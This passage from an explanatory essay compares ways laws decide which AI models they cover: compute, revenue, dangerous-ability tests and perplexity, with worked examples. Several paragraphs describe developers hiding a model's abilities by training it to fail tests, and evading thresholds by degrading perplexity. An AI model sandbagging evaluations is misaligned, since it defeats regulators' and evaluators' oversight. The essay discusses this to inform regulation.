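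Deciding coverage by the number of users, as China does for safety assessments of companion services, makes more sense when the harm comes from wide use. Someone can become dependent on a chatbot that has very few users, but dependence can become widespread only if many people use it.

### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

A law can target particular harms most directly by listing dangerous abilities. Such a law would still cover a system if developers learned to train it with a tenth of the computation, and it would not exempt a laboratory just because it had no customers. It would also cover systems that have a listed ability but are weak in other fields.

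It is hard to specify a level of ability that evaluators can test. A ban on systems that can "help" make a pathogen could apply to a search engine. A better rule might require a test in which 40 people with no laboratory training, half of them using the system, attempt a set of harmless steps that resemble the dangerous ones. If 12 of the 20 people with the system complete the steps and 2 of the 20 without it do, the system makes a large difference. The law would still have to specify how large a difference is too much.

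Such a test takes more work than adding up operations, and it comes late, because a developer cannot be sure which abilities a model will have until it has at least partly trained it. This is a particular problem for the Sanders–Casar bill, which prohibits developing a system with a listed ability. A laboratory could violate the ban partway through a training run and find out only from the next test.

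Developers could also hide a model's abilities, for example by training it to refuse or fail the test questions. Evaluators would need to try to get the model to show these abilities by changing the instructions, adding tools and training it further. Even then, failing to find an ability would not prove that the model lacked it.

SB 53 uses compute and size to determine which developers have duties, and bases some of those duties on what their models can do. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping to create a biological weapon. The developer sets its own thresholds. This avoids writing a poor test into the law, but gives the public limited protection against a developer that sets its thresholds too high.

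### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first proposed basing industry-wide limits on perplexity and also published the company's own scores. Stanciuc (2026) reported his proposal on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, a week before Altman and Brockman took it up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) said the limits could depend "partly" on perplexity, and Constantin quotes OpenAI describing perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

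Perplexity uses the same penalty as the earlier example of the bookkeeper. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$th token that actually appeared, its perplexity on a text of $N$ tokens is:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}}$$

Lower is better. Suppose the text is "The nurse went home" and each word is one token:

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Penalty in bits |
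|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| nurse | 1/64 | 6 |
| went | 1/8 | 3 |
| home | 1/2 | 1 |

The penalties add up to 12 bits, or 3 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. If the previous sentence had mentioned a hospital ward, a better model might have given "nurse" a probability of 1/4. The total would then be 8 bits and the perplexity 4.

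Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger because it usually falls when a laboratory finds a way to produce a better model with the same number of operations. A developer can also track perplexity during training and stop before it reaches a limit.

But laboratories can't compare raw scores unless they divide text in the same way. If another model split "The nurse went home" into six tokens, with the same total penalty of 12 bits, its average would be 2 bits per token and its perplexity 4. It would appear far better, although it gave the sentence the same overall probability. A shared limit would need a fixed unit, such as bits per character, and the same test text. The text would also have to be new and secret, because a model that had memorised it would have a perplexity close to 1.

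Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts human writing, not how good it is at the subject of the writing. In the bookkeeper example, the model that allowed for her mistakes has a perplexity of about 1.4. The model that was better at arithmetic has a perplexity of 2, so it would look less intelligent by this measure. In this respect, perplexity is closer to the second half of the definition, the ability to simulate a human, than to the first.

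Some of the abilities that worry regulators may barely affect a model's perplexity. Training a model to complete long programming tasks by trial and error can make it a much better hacker without improving its predictions of novels and news articles. Kang and colleagues found that training models as assistants made them worse at predicting what people say. A regulator could measure perplexity before such training, but would then miss what the training added. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect tools or teamwork. For example, connecting 700 copies of a model to a message board leaves each copy's perplexity unchanged.

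A limit would also be hard to set. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have a perplexity above 1. As models approach that minimum, a small fall in perplexity might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Altman and Brockman have not proposed a figure.

### One model under every trigger

A hypothetical laboratory with $200 million in annual revenue has trained a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells it in Europe, California and New York. The model programs better than 99% of professionals and has tripled the speed of the laboratory's own AI research. It outperforms the median skilled adult at 60% of non-physical tasks and the best specialists at 5%. It retains no memory between sessions.

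For this comparison, suppose that both bills had become law without changes and that the RAISE Act was already in force.

| Trigger | Does it apply? | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part definition | No, because of the weak memory | Not while people are better at anything | Depends on the law |
| Section 1535 | Not to the laboratory | Never | None; the Pentagon may study the model |
| S.2938 | No | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Take part in testing |
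| Sanders–Casar summary, "match or exceed" | Probably | Once it matches people across "a broad range" | Do not develop or deploy |
| Sanders–Casar bill, "exceed" in "most" | Yes against median adults, no against the best specialists | Once it exceeds the comparison group | Do not develop or deploy |
| Sanders–Casar precursor list | Almost certainly | Once it can greatly speed up AI research | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy |
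| Sanders–Casar pause | Yes | From 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Stop until the rules exist, then obtain a charter |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless the laboratory rebuts the presumption | Once it passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations or the laboratory knows it will | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | No | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on the model, report incidents |
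| New York RAISE Act | No | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| Perplexity | Unknown | No limit exists yet | Show that safeguards are adequate |

One rule would therefore ban the same model that another leaves free of any duty. The most demanding definition would protect the public least. The model falls outside the two-part definition because its memory is poor, although memory has little to do with how quickly it can find a security hole.

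If the laboratory then uses another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on further training, its total under SB 53 rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, because the law counts later training as well as the original run. The laboratory would have to publish a report on the model, report serious incidents, and join the testing programme under S.2938. Its revenue would still be too low for the framework duty or New York's rules to apply.

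If the laboratory instead gave the original model a notebook to store what it learned, the operation count and perplexity would not change, but the model might be able to work on a single project for months. Only the triggers based on abilities would reflect this, and a regulator would first have to decide whether a notebook counts as memory.

### Choosing a trigger

A compute threshold is the clearest trigger, because two honest engineers with the same records should get nearly the same number. Revenue is almost as clear. A list of abilities can be fairly clear if it specifies tests and levels, but phrases such as "greatly accelerate" and "a broad range" are vague. Perplexity would be clear if everyone agreed on the text, unit and stage of training used to measure it.

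These criteria also differ in how easily a developer can avoid them. To stay below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a laboratory could stop training at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or have a large model generate material from which a small one learns. A revenue threshold is harder to avoid without giving up sales, though a company that wants to develop its system in secret would be willing to do that. A developer could get around a perplexity limit by deliberately making its final model worse at predicting the test text. Hiding a dangerous ability is much easier when outside evaluators see only the model's answers to a few questions than when they can study it for weeks and train it further.

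How closely a criterion for coverage tracks the risk matters most when the law imposes severe duties. Training compute was a reasonable rough guide to risk when the most capable models were nearly always those with the most training, but Kaplan's statement suggests that it is now a poor one. Revenue is a worse guide than compute. Tests of particular abilities track risk best, especially for hacking and biological weapons, where evaluators know roughly what to look for.

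A law could use different triggers for different duties. A low compute threshold might require only testing and incident reports, and the test results would then decide whether stricter rules applied. Suppose a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations covers 100 models, of which 95 are harmless, and testing costs $1 million per model. Testing the harmless models would waste $95 million. If the same threshold triggered a ban and each model was worth $1 billion to its developer, banning the harmless models would cost developers $95 billion.

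The low threshold would still miss a dangerous model trained with very little computation, so the regulator would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate particular models. It would need to learn about them, perhaps from incident reports or whistleblowers. Tests would have to start before release, or before internal use for the most capable systems.
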